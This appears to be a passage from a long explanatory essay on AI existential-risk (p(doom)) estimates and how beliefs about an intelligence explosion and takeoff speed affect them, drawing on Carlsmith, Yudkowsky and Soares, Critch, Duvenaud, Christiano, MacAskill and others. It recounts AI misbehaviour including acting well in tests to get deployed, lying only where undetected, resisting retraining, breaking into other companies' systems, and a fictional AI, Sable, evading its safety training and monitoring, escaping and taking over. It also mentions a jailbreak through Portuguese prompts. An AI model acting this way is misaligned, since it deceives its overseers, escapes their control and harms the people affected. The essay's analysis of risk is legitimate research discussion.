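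In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban on further AI development if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no small fix would have prevented it. Small accidents are common but persuade few people. The most persuasive accidents may never happen, or may kill too many people for a ban to help. A fast takeoff leaves less time for an accident large enough to prompt a ban but small enough for a ban to still help. People are also tempted to blame accidents on human error, as Anthropic mostly did when it first disclosed its own models' break-ins.

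Another problem is that developers can test an alignment method only on the systems they already have. Carlsmith compares this to detecting lies. Adults can usually tell when a child is lying, but that doesn't prepare them for a liar much cleverer than they are. A capable AI with the goal of being deployed has a strong incentive to behave well in tests, whatever it intends to do later. This would be a problem at any speed, but a fast takeoff widens the gap between the systems researchers have studied and the ones people depend on.

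*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes the AI industry's main plan for alignment as a sequence of automated researchers, in which each generation helps to train a slightly more capable one. People could check whether the last handover had worked if generations were a year apart, but with only a week they would mostly have to rely on what the AI told them.

AI could also speed up safety research. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but expect safety and capability to advance unevenly, so that new abilities sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Whether speed makes this worse depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose AI passes through ten stages on the way to superintelligence. If developers have a year to prepare for each stage and each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is just under 10%. If they have only a month for each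 stage and the risk per stage triples to 3%, the total is about 26%.

But some risks grow with time rather than with the number of stages. If there is a 1% chance each year that terrorists use AI to destroy civilisation, the risk is almost 10% over ten years but less than 1% over ten months. A fast takeoff would then be safer, if the resulting superintelligence could stop the terrorists and was itself under control.

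Finally, a fast takeoff could turn a small head start into a decisive lead, leaving nobody able to resist the leading AI or the people who control it. Carlsmith points out that an AI can be better than the best individual people without being better than large organisations with their own AI. An AI seeking more power might also need chips, laboratories or factories, which it could not get just by thinking faster.

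A large lead could even help safety. Carlsmith notes that safer methods may cost money or make a system less capable, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A project that is far ahead can use these methods without losing its lead, while one of ten evenly matched companies may fall behind if it does. A fast takeoff with one clear leader would therefore make everybody's safety depend on how careful that leader is.

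### Catastrophe without an explosion

Unlike some others, Carlsmith thought AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a fast takeoff, a single dominant system or self-improvement. The best-known descriptions of a slower catastrophe are Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" and the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

Growiec and Prettner explain how competition could produce this result. A company lets AI make more of its decisions because AI is cheaper and faster. Its competitors might prefer to keep people in charge, but they have to follow or lose customers. Armies are under similar pressure. If this happens throughout the economy, people can lose control without anyone deciding that they should. Growiec and Prettner cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies run entirely by AI trade mostly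 with each other and no longer serve human needs.

Grey and Segerie stress that no single AI has to misbehave for this kind of harm to happen. People might come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, or lose the ability to tell which information is true. Reversing course also gets harder over time, because a country that has built its economy around AI would lose a great deal by giving it up.

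A slow takeoff would provide more warnings, but Carlsmith doubted that they would be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but it is still unsolved. Developers might also respond to a warning with a fix that only hides the problem. If they penalise an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. AI would also get better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grew, and people might conclude that they had solved the problem.

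Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued the opposite: if progress is gradual and AI tends to develop dangerous goals, people should see signs of this long before it becomes catastrophic, and would hopefully stop building systems that kept failing. This is a good argument about failures that people recognise, such as a break-in, but it is weaker against gradual disempowerment, where each step may look like an improvement. For example, a hospital that lets AI make its staffing decisions because patients do better has no reason to report an incident.

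Fear of a slow catastrophe doesn't imply that a sudden one is unlikely. According to a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which Carlsmith asked for feedback, journalists took an early draft of Christiano's essay to mean that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was fairly low. The two conditional risks in the formula are separate numbers, and both can be high.

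### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the risk by splitting it into six claims about the world before 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that doesn't seek power than one that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
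| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he changed his mind about takeoff speed or something else.

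None of Carlsmith's premises refers to an intelligence explosion. In the discussion under his forum post, he said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could also be read as an argument with several steps, including a fast takeoff and the decisive advantage it would probably give a superintelligence. That argument fails without a fast takeoff, whereas a slower takeoff only changes some of the probabilities in Carlsmith's.

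The premises about damage and disempowerment depend most on takeoff speed. One reason Carlsmith gave for doubting that AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage was that he expected people to get warnings first. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought damage on that scale could easily stop short of disempowering everyone, especially in a slower takeoff.

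The following adjustments, which are not his, illustrate how an explosion could change his total. An explosion would make the first premise certain, which raises the product from 5% to about 8%. If it also raised the probability of enormous damage from 65% to 80%, and that of disempowerment from 40% to 70%, the total would be 17%. So in this example, speed raises the total more than the existence of powerful AI does. Readers who think the models of 2026 already fit the description in the first premise can start from 8% even if they don't expect an explosion.

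Carlsmith didn't want anyone to put much weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The change from 5% to 17% is large, but both figures are well within the 1% to 40% range.

### An explosion that comes after the takeover

Growiec and Prettner use only four probabilities:

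- p₁: AI that does every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a given period.
- p₂: This AI takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere.
- p₃: Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄: Its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change or it turns out to have misunderstood what people need.

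There are two paths to doom, one immediate and one delayed, so they add the probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four are 50%, the immediate path contributes 12.5% and the delayed path 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner argue that economic growth cannot explode until humans have lost control, because slow human decisions would hold it back. Most people who fear an explosion instead think that it could cause the loss of control. If every takeover led to such an explosion, the 50% figures would imply a 75% risk of doom with an explosion and none without one, a far larger gap than Maya's.

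The gap looks less striking given what Growiec and Prettner mean by an explosion. They expect output to grow by perhaps 20% to 30% a year, which would double it every two and a half to four years. Christiano would call that a slow takeoff if no faster doubling came first. Their "takeover" also includes people voluntarily handing over decisions. Someone else could therefore describe the same future as gradual disempowerment and enter it on the opposite side of the formula.

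Growiec and Prettner also calculated how much risk would be worth taking for faster growth. They imagined a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must choose between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and AI that raises it to 30% but might cause extinction. With their preferred assumptions, the planner should accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If the danger came 50 years later, because the AI could not correct its goals, the limit would be about 1.2%. If extinction were certain, the planner should accept the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

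Faster growth hardly changes the answer. The planner would accept a 0.11% risk for growth of 5% a year and only 0.30% for growth of 40%, because each increase in wealth adds less to people's welfare than the last. Growiec and Prettner measure welfare from consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ says how quickly extra consumption loses its value. C is a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. With their preferred θ of 1.5, consuming 100 times the minimum gives a welfare of 1.8, and consuming 10,000 times the minimum gives 1.98. Welfare can never exceed 2, so even an explosion has little left to offer people who are already well off.

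This result depends heavily on θ. The planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if θ is 1, because welfare then has no upper limit, but only about a 0.001% risk if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 realistic, based on studies of how individuals treat risk, but admit that nobody knows whether humanity should treat extinction the same way. The baseline also leaves out lives that AI might save by curing diseases, and counting them would make the gamble more attractive. Still, most quoted p(doom) figures are many times higher than 0.28%, so anyone who accepts those figures and a θ of 1.5 should not want to build this kind of AI yet.

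### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead of catastrophe. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive for the next few thousand years:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientists never work out how to make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
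- **Oversight:** People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers of protection fail. "Destroyed" includes a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI governs and otherwise leaves people alone. The probability of doom is the product of the four layers' chances of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed.

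| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of the chance that each layer fails differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to justify a p(doom) below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of success must still be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to get p(doom) down to 5%.

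An intelligence explosion would weaken several layers at once. It would mean that AI progress had not plateaued. It would also leave less time for an accident that might persuade governments to agree on a ban, and oversight would have to keep up with rapidly improving AI. Suppose that, for the moderate optimist, an explosion lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 20% and of successful oversight from 50% to 30%, while the chance of successful alignment stays at 50%. The risk is then 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28%, more than four times the original figure.

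The number of layers also affects the result. Giving every layer a 50% chance produces 12.5% with three layers, 6.25% with four and about 3% with five. Cappelen and colleagues have reasons for using four, but another author could merge the two plateau layers or split oversight into detecting dangerous AI and disabling it. The new layers should get different probabilities, but people may keep answering 50% out of habit.

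### Does multiplying many steps understate the risk?

Yudkowsky calls a similar error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith, who cites him, lists three ways a long chain of probabilities can go wrong. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the total. They struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. And the catastrophe might happen even if one of the steps is false.

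The possibility of an explosion shows how far the second error can lower an estimate. Suppose an explosion has a 50% chance of happening, and humanity has three safeguards. Each has a 90% chance of failing if there is an explosion and a 10% chance if there isn't, independently of the others in either case. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three gives a 12.5% chance that all of them fail. But the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% if there is an explosion and 0.1% if there isn't, which averages to 36.5%, almost three times as high. The 12.5% figure is too low because if one safeguard has failed, there is probably an explosion, and the others are likely to fail too.

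Rob, a commenter on Carlsmith's forum post, objected more broadly that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which he thought far too confident. It seemed to him that AI was heading for catastrophe unless something surprising happened. He suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy explained much of the disagreement, but admitted that a long list of unlikely conditions can justify a low probability.

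Carlsmith replied that a single overall estimate can also mislead, by hiding how many things would have to go wrong. To check his answer, he had written a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence, since he already knew his original answer and deliberately made the versions consistent. In the report, he added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises, and in the discussion he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%.

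Another commenter drew on forecasting experience to defend the method. People asked about the chance of a war, for instance, tend to take an angry exchange between two countries too seriously and overlook the steps that would have to follow it. Going through those steps usually lowers the estimate and makes it more accurate. But the longest chain the commenter could remember using had four steps, and it was about geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. The commenter also warned of the opposite error, in which someone thinks of many possible routes to an outcome, finds none of them too improbable, and concludes too quickly that the outcome is likely.

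*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports Nate Soares's concern that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as something that needs many conditions, when it may be more natural to think of many separate ways it could happen. The review makes the related objection that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Reaching such a state is harder than avoiding a catastrophe until 2070.

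The speed of the takeoff partly determines whether catastrophe requires several failures or only one. Suppose humanity has to get three independent things right, with an 80% chance of success at each. In a slow takeoff, people may have time to recover from a mistake, so catastrophe happens only if all three go wrong, a probability of 0.8%. In a fast takeoff, a single mistake might be fatal, and the probability of at least one is 49%. Someone who considers the two kinds of takeoff equally likely would have a p(doom) of about 25%, nearly all of it from the fast one. A supporter of the gradual-disempowerment argument would reject the 0.8%, because people only recover from mistakes that they notice and still have the power to correct.

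## Do the highest and lowest estimates come from different views of the intelligence explosion?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion and thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects no explosion and thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Their estimates match their views of takeoff, but other people don't fit this pattern. The philosopher William MacAskill expects AI to speed up AI research enormously but has put the risk at 1% to 10%. The computer scientist David Duvenaud puts it at 70% to 80% because of a slow process that needs no explosion.

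### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give Yudkowsky more than 95%, but the book defends a conditional claim. According to *Book Review*, a discussion of the book on LessWrong, the claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence in anything like present circumstances, using anything close to current techniques, everyone dies. The reviewer agreed after adding the word "probably". Someone could accept the whole claim and still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to ban superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

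The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a language model performs well, rather than writing goals into it. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains that this tends to create a mess of partly conflicting drives that together happen to produce good behaviour in training. A more capable AI has options that its training never covered, and the same drives can then produce different behaviour. Something similar happened to humans. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but once their descendants had contraception, many chose to have few or none.

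Companies correct the bad behaviour they notice, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the corrections are shallow. In one of their examples, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users found that asking for forbidden material in Portuguese helped them get round the training. This argument doesn't require AI to improve at any particular speed.

### Does their argument need a sudden jump?

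In a review on X, MacAskill objected that the book skips the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. He doesn't think people will have to align a superintelligence in one step. They could use AI slightly below human ability to help align human-level AI, then use that to help align the next system, and so on. They would also learn a lot by studying nearly superintelligent systems.

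Bensinger answered that gradual progress barely improves the odds. He compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, which is better but probably still kills the driver. He also imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Even if the army grows slowly, the general will one day be able to win, and his loyalty until then proves little about what he will do next.

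But the ruler could use the time to replace the general or split the army between two rivals. Bensinger doubts that AI companies would do anything equivalent. He points out that people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and then companies rushed to connect their best models to the internet. His pessimism about a slow takeoff therefore depends partly on how he expects companies to behave.

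It also depends on how hard he thinks alignment is. Suppose a slow takeoff gives developers five independent chances to find a method that works, while a fast one gives them only one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the risk of failure falls from 80% with one attempt to 33% with five. If each has a 1% chance, the risk falls only from 99% to 95%. Extra time therefore reduces the risk much more if alignment is difficult than if it is close to hopeless.

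Much of the argument about jumps concerned the book's story about an AI called Sable. Its company leaves it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable decides to acquire new skills, works out how to get past its safety training, escapes, and takes over the world within months. In *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier had accused the book of relying on FOOM. In the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she withdrew the word but still thought the story needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier AI.

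Sable's abilities stall at around the human level, and Bensinger calls the story a soft takeoff. He expects that AI will speed up its own development, but says the book assumes it won't, partly to show that its argument doesn't depend on this. Collier was therefore objecting to the idea that an AI becomes dangerous overnight and that nothing its developers learned from earlier models helps, rather than to an intelligence explosion.

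Other commenters replied that Sable differs from its predecessors only in degree. According to the book, AI models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024. Sable's extra power comes from three technical advances, which one commenter compared to the changes between real generations of language models. Another commenter conceded part of Collier's point, because Sable does develop a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the company's monitoring at the same moment. But monitoring can also fail without any gain in ability. If a model develops a sense of humour, an overseer without one may take its sarcasm literally.

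Collier's better objection is that no particular level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over the world. An AI might far exceed human experts and still fail, for example because its plan needs biological experiments that take a long time to set up. The biologists she asked were all extremely sceptical that AI could skip such experiments. She thinks there is a wide range of abilities between "better than experts" and "able to defeat everyone", and that the outcome in that range depends on how people and other AI systems respond.

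A fast takeoff would carry AI through that range before anyone could do much. If takeoff is slow, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that nothing people do in the meantime will work. Collier said she would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is much harder to defend without a sudden jump, though the danger they describe doesn't require one.

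### An explosion with two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the probability at 70% to 80%, described a much more detailed scenario. In *AI 2027*, which he and four co-authors published in April 2025, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and then takes over AI research. Their separate takeoff forecast gave a median of about one year from that point to superintelligence, with wide margins of error. It assumed that by the time AI became a superhuman programmer, it would be making algorithms improve five times as fast as people could alone. For comparison, Cotra inferred from METR's findings that in October 2026 Anthropic's algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before.

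The *AI 2027* scenario splits in late 2027, when the leading company finds evidence that its AI is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the AI with one it can monitor, and people survive. Both endings contain an intelligence explosion, so even in this story the explosion doesn't determine the outcome. Collier preferred it to Sable's story because humanity could have succeeded and fails through plausible human mistakes.

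In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than before, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A later start to takeoff is no reason by itself to expect a slower or safer one, although it would give governments and alignment researchers more time to prepare.

### High estimates without a sudden jump

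Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has one of the highest figures of anyone who publishes a breakdown. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives about a 35% chance that humanity will lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. He thinks governments could reduce this risk by prohibiting "uncontrolled intelligence explosions", by which he means fully automated AI research. He adds another 50% for a slower process after AGI arrives. In this scenario, AI gradually takes over the industries that keep an economy running until that economy no longer needs people, and pollution, shortages or war kill the survivors between 2040 and 2050. This brings his estimate to an 85% chance of extinction by 2050.

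The slower process accounts for most of Critch's p(doom). His figures imply a 65% chance that humanity survives the arrival of AGI, and in 77% of those futures (50 of the 65 percentage points) the slower process later kills everyone. If a ban on uncontrolled explosions eliminated the 35% risk, and the slower process were as likely to kill everyone in the futures where the ban prevented extinction as in the others, his p(doom) would fall only from 85% to 77%. He works on AI in healthcare because he thinks people will keep some economic power for as long as large industries exist to look after them.

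Critch also wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who later left mathematics research to work on AI safety. They sort extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Every possible case fits at least one of their five categories, and they illustrate each category with a story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Part played by AI improving AI |
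|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become most of the workforce and the electorate, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve | None |
| States | Automated drone armies retaliate for every border violation until the war is global | None |
| Companies or other institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one releases a deadly pathogen | AI does most AI research, which leads to self-sufficient robot fleets |
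| A few individuals | Terrorists rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works | None |
| AI | A social media AI obtains a stolen copy of an AGI, and the two seize the internet and many robots | The AGI upgrades the other AI to its own level |

None of the stories requires AI to improve itself repeatedly until it is far beyond everyone else. The story about AI comes closest, but its social media system gets its new abilities from another company's work. The stories assume rapid progress in robotics, and in most of them AI systems end up with a great deal of military or economic power. Critch and Tsimerman wrote them to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and gave no probabilities. A plausible story shows that an outcome is possible, but each added detail makes that exact story less likely.

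Duvenaud's estimate depends almost entirely on a slow process. He is a professor at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, and he co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment". Rob Wiblin interviewed him in August 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Wiblin's summary gives Duvenaud's probability of doom by 2100 as 70% to 80%, where doom means the destruction of much of what humanity values. This outcome is broader than the extinction Critch estimates, and the deadline is much later. A podcast episode in April 2025 advertised Duvenaud's p(doom) as 85%, so his estimate seems to vary a little.

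Duvenaud thinks people could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its operator wanted. Once people can't earn a living, many may depend on payments from the state, and the only way to get more is to lobby for it. Citizens could become something like full-time activists, with each group competing for a larger share. He also imagines that keeping ordinary humans around might come to look irresponsible, because the resources needed to support one person could run millions of simulated beings who seem more sympathetic and morally better.

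If alignment works, though, people could ask their AI systems how to avoid this. A government with honest and extremely capable advisers would at least see the danger coming. Duvenaud's argument requires competition so strong that knowing about the problem isn't enough to prevent it. That has happened with arms races, but not with every shared danger. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, gave a figure of 75% on the *Smart Cookies* podcast.

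Paul Christiano's estimate is lower. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future at 46%, including a 22% chance that AI takes over. The 22% combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows in a diagram, and a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but later build smarter ones that do. The other 24 points cover futures that people spoil without an AI takeover, for example through a far more destructive war or a permanent dystopia.

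Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that most people would survive an AI takeover, mainly because AI might care about humans a little. He warned readers to treat his figures as accurate to half a significant figure, and said he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same question on different days.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards, and many of the disasters he worried about would come from people having to cope with so much change at once. His estimate therefore depends on rapid progress, but not on one system suddenly pulling ahead. He didn't rule out a sudden takeoff, either. According to Bensinger, Christiano said in 2022 that he might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. Christiano lost the bet, but Bensinger didn't know what probability he gave afterwards.

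### MacAskill expects a milder explosion

MacAskill calls the acceleration of AI research the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI does all of this research, a single year will bring as much progress as three to five years at current rates. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%.

MacAskill gave his 1% to 10% for existential risk from AI on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and when he repeated the figure he added that it depends on exactly what one means. In his reply to Bensinger, he described the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", and gave 1% to 40% as an example of that range. He wrote that several researchers share his general outlook but have higher estimates. He thought the milder explosion he expects might explain much of the difference between him and people such as the researcher Carl Shulman. His own explanation is unusually direct evidence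 that views on takeoff speed affect someone's p(doom).

It can't explain MacAskill's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. If he agreed with them that a very large explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, those scenarios alone would give him a p(doom) of 10% to 20%, which is above the range he gave on the podcast. He must think people have a reasonable chance of surviving even a very large explosion.

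One of his reasons is that a misaligned AI might not try to take over. If it dislikes risk and keeps its promises, it might accept a deal with people rather than attempt an uprising that could fail. Bensinger replied that seizing control can sometimes be safer, because an AI that leaves people in charge risks having them build a bolder AI, which might then threaten it. This disagreement is about what AI systems will want and how they will behave, and it would remain even if both men expected the same takeoff.

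MacAskill also thinks how an explosion happens matters more than when. He leans towards thinking that faster AI development now would be mildly good, because an explosion that begins while computer chips are scarcer would be slower and stop sooner. Someone who thought alignment needed decades of research would find it hard to agree.

Although his figure for takeover is low, he worries that a small group of people could use AI to seize power, and he expects humanity to waste most of its potential even if alignment succeeds. Some of those futures might count as doom under Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

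### Hanson and LeCun doubt the explosion

In a 2017 blog post, "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now", Robin Hanson argued that only FOOM, a sudden intelligence explosion in one place, would justify working on AI risk so far in advance. If AI instead improves gradually in many companies, engineers will see how the systems work and where they go wrong before any of them is very powerful. Fixing those problems then would take much less effort than guessing at them decades earlier. FOOM would leave no such opportunity. Hanson thought it unlikely, but accepted that some people should prepare for it anyway.

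Hanson's argument is about timing as much as danger. In 2017, nobody could study an AI that contributed to most of a company's research or one that broke out of its test environment. Researchers can now study both, so most of his reason for waiting is gone, even for someone who agrees with him that FOOM won't happen.

Hanson also counts fewer outcomes as disasters. In his 2023 *Quillette* essay "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", he compared advanced AI to humanity's descendants, who are bound to differ from us and will eventually replace us whether or not they are human. Even if he and Duvenaud expected the same events over the next century, Hanson might not call them doom.

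By April 2024, LeCun had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at less than 0.01%. That March, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that superintelligence would not arrive suddenly and that developers would make AI safer step by step as it improved. He also said that an intelligent machine would not want power unless somebody built in the desire to dominate others, which in his view evolved in social animals such as humans and chimpanzees.

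Doubt about an explosion can't by itself produce a figure as low as 0.01%. Someone who gives an explosion even a 10% chance must also believe that fewer than one explosion in a thousand would end in extinction, and be almost as confident that no slower route would end that way. LeCun's figure therefore depends heavily on his belief that AI will be easy to control. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic counts against his view of how AI will progress, but does not show that AI will want power. The incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems are more relevant to that question, because they show that AI can do serious damage by pursuing a task too hard, without any wish to dominate.

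### Fast AI in a slow society

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason to doubt that AI will transform the world suddenly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. By November 2026 they were studying self-improvement directly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure how close AI is to automating AI research.

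Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. If AI discovered a drug in a day, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials to show that it is safe. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make such trials faster, whereas they accuse many AI executives of assuming that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. They were surprised to find some of the industry's strongest critics assuming the same.

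They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that AI agents wrote. Sherburn's results on choosing experiments are evidence against such a gap, but only for problems that the models were given.

Kapoor and colleagues give no p(doom) in their announcement, and it would be wrong to infer a very low one. They treat alignment as only one of many defences society needs, and call the ability to withstand harm the most neglected. Their point about slow institutions is also more reassuring about some dangers than others, because a drug company has to wait for a regulator but an AI that breaks into computers or a terrorist who makes a virus does not. Institutions also offer little protection against gradual disempowerment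 if they themselves hand over decisions to AI.

### Which beliefs make the difference?

The table covers a small number of prominent people, so it shows which combinations of beliefs are possible, not how common they are.

| View | Person | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an explosion, high estimate | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | near-certain | everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
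| | Kokotajlo (2025) | 70–80% | AI catastrophe |
| High estimate without a sudden jump | Critch (2024) | 85% | extinction by 2050 |
| | Duvenaud (2025) | 70–80% | loss of much of what humanity values by 2100 |
| | Krueger | 75% | AI catastrophe |
| | Christiano (2023) | 46% | humanity's future irreversibly spoiled within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Takes an explosion seriously, lower estimate | MacAskill (2025) | 1–10% | existential risk from AI |
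| Doubts an explosion, low estimate | Hanson (2017) | low | argues against early alarm unless FOOM is likely |
| | LeCun (2024) | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Expects institutions to set the pace | Kapoor and colleagues (2026) | none | |

People can have a high p(doom) without believing in an intelligence explosion. Critch's would still be high if nobody ever automated AI research, and Duvenaud's main argument doesn't mention an explosion. A reviewer of Carlsmith's report, however, thought in 2021 that the doom scenarios needed either FOOM or many AI systems that all hide their intentions for a long time, since otherwise people would correct the problems as they appeared. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to seize power gradually, but it doesn't affect Duvenaud's argument, which involves no deception.

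Believing in an explosion isn't enough to produce a high estimate either, as MacAskill's figure shows. Expecting one raises the estimates of people who think alignment is possible but needs time, and this seems to account for much of the gap between MacAskill's and Shulman's estimates. It makes little difference to the estimates of Bensinger, who expects people to fail either way, or of someone like LeCun, who thinks AI won't seek power however fast it improves.

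Yudkowsky's and MacAskill's views on the difficulty of alignment explain the gap between their estimates better than their views on takeoff do. Christiano's figures show how much depends on that difficulty. When a commenter put the chance of disaster without an adequate response from society at more than 95%, Christiano replied that he put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one, and 15% given the efforts he expected. The two conditions differ slightly, because an inadequate response has failed by definition, but Christiano thought the numbers reflected a real disagreement. He had "very little idea about how real a problem takeover will be" and little sympathy for anyone who felt sure either way.

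People who fear gradual disempowerment put less weight on alignment. Duvenaud expects disaster even if researchers solve it, because he doubts that governments and markets will keep serving people who are no longer useful to them. Hanson disagrees with him mainly about whether such a future would be bad.

The same news should therefore affect these people's estimates very differently. If METR found next year that progress at Anthropic had become five times as fast, MacAskill would have good reason to raise his estimate, because his estimate assumes a milder explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares could hardly raise theirs, because they are already nearly certain of their conditional claim. A proven method for aligning superintelligence should sharply lower their estimate but would leave most of Duvenaud's in place.

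## What do surveys of researchers show?

Most AI researchers have never published a p(doom), and the people who have are an unusual group, so surveys are the best way to find out what researchers think. In the largest survey, from 2023, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong. Survey reports usually give the two sets of answers separately, so it is harder to tell whether the researchers who accept that argument are also the ones who fear extinction.

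In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked, among other things, how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention Michie's poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report a more detailed one of their own.

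### From human-level AI to superintelligence

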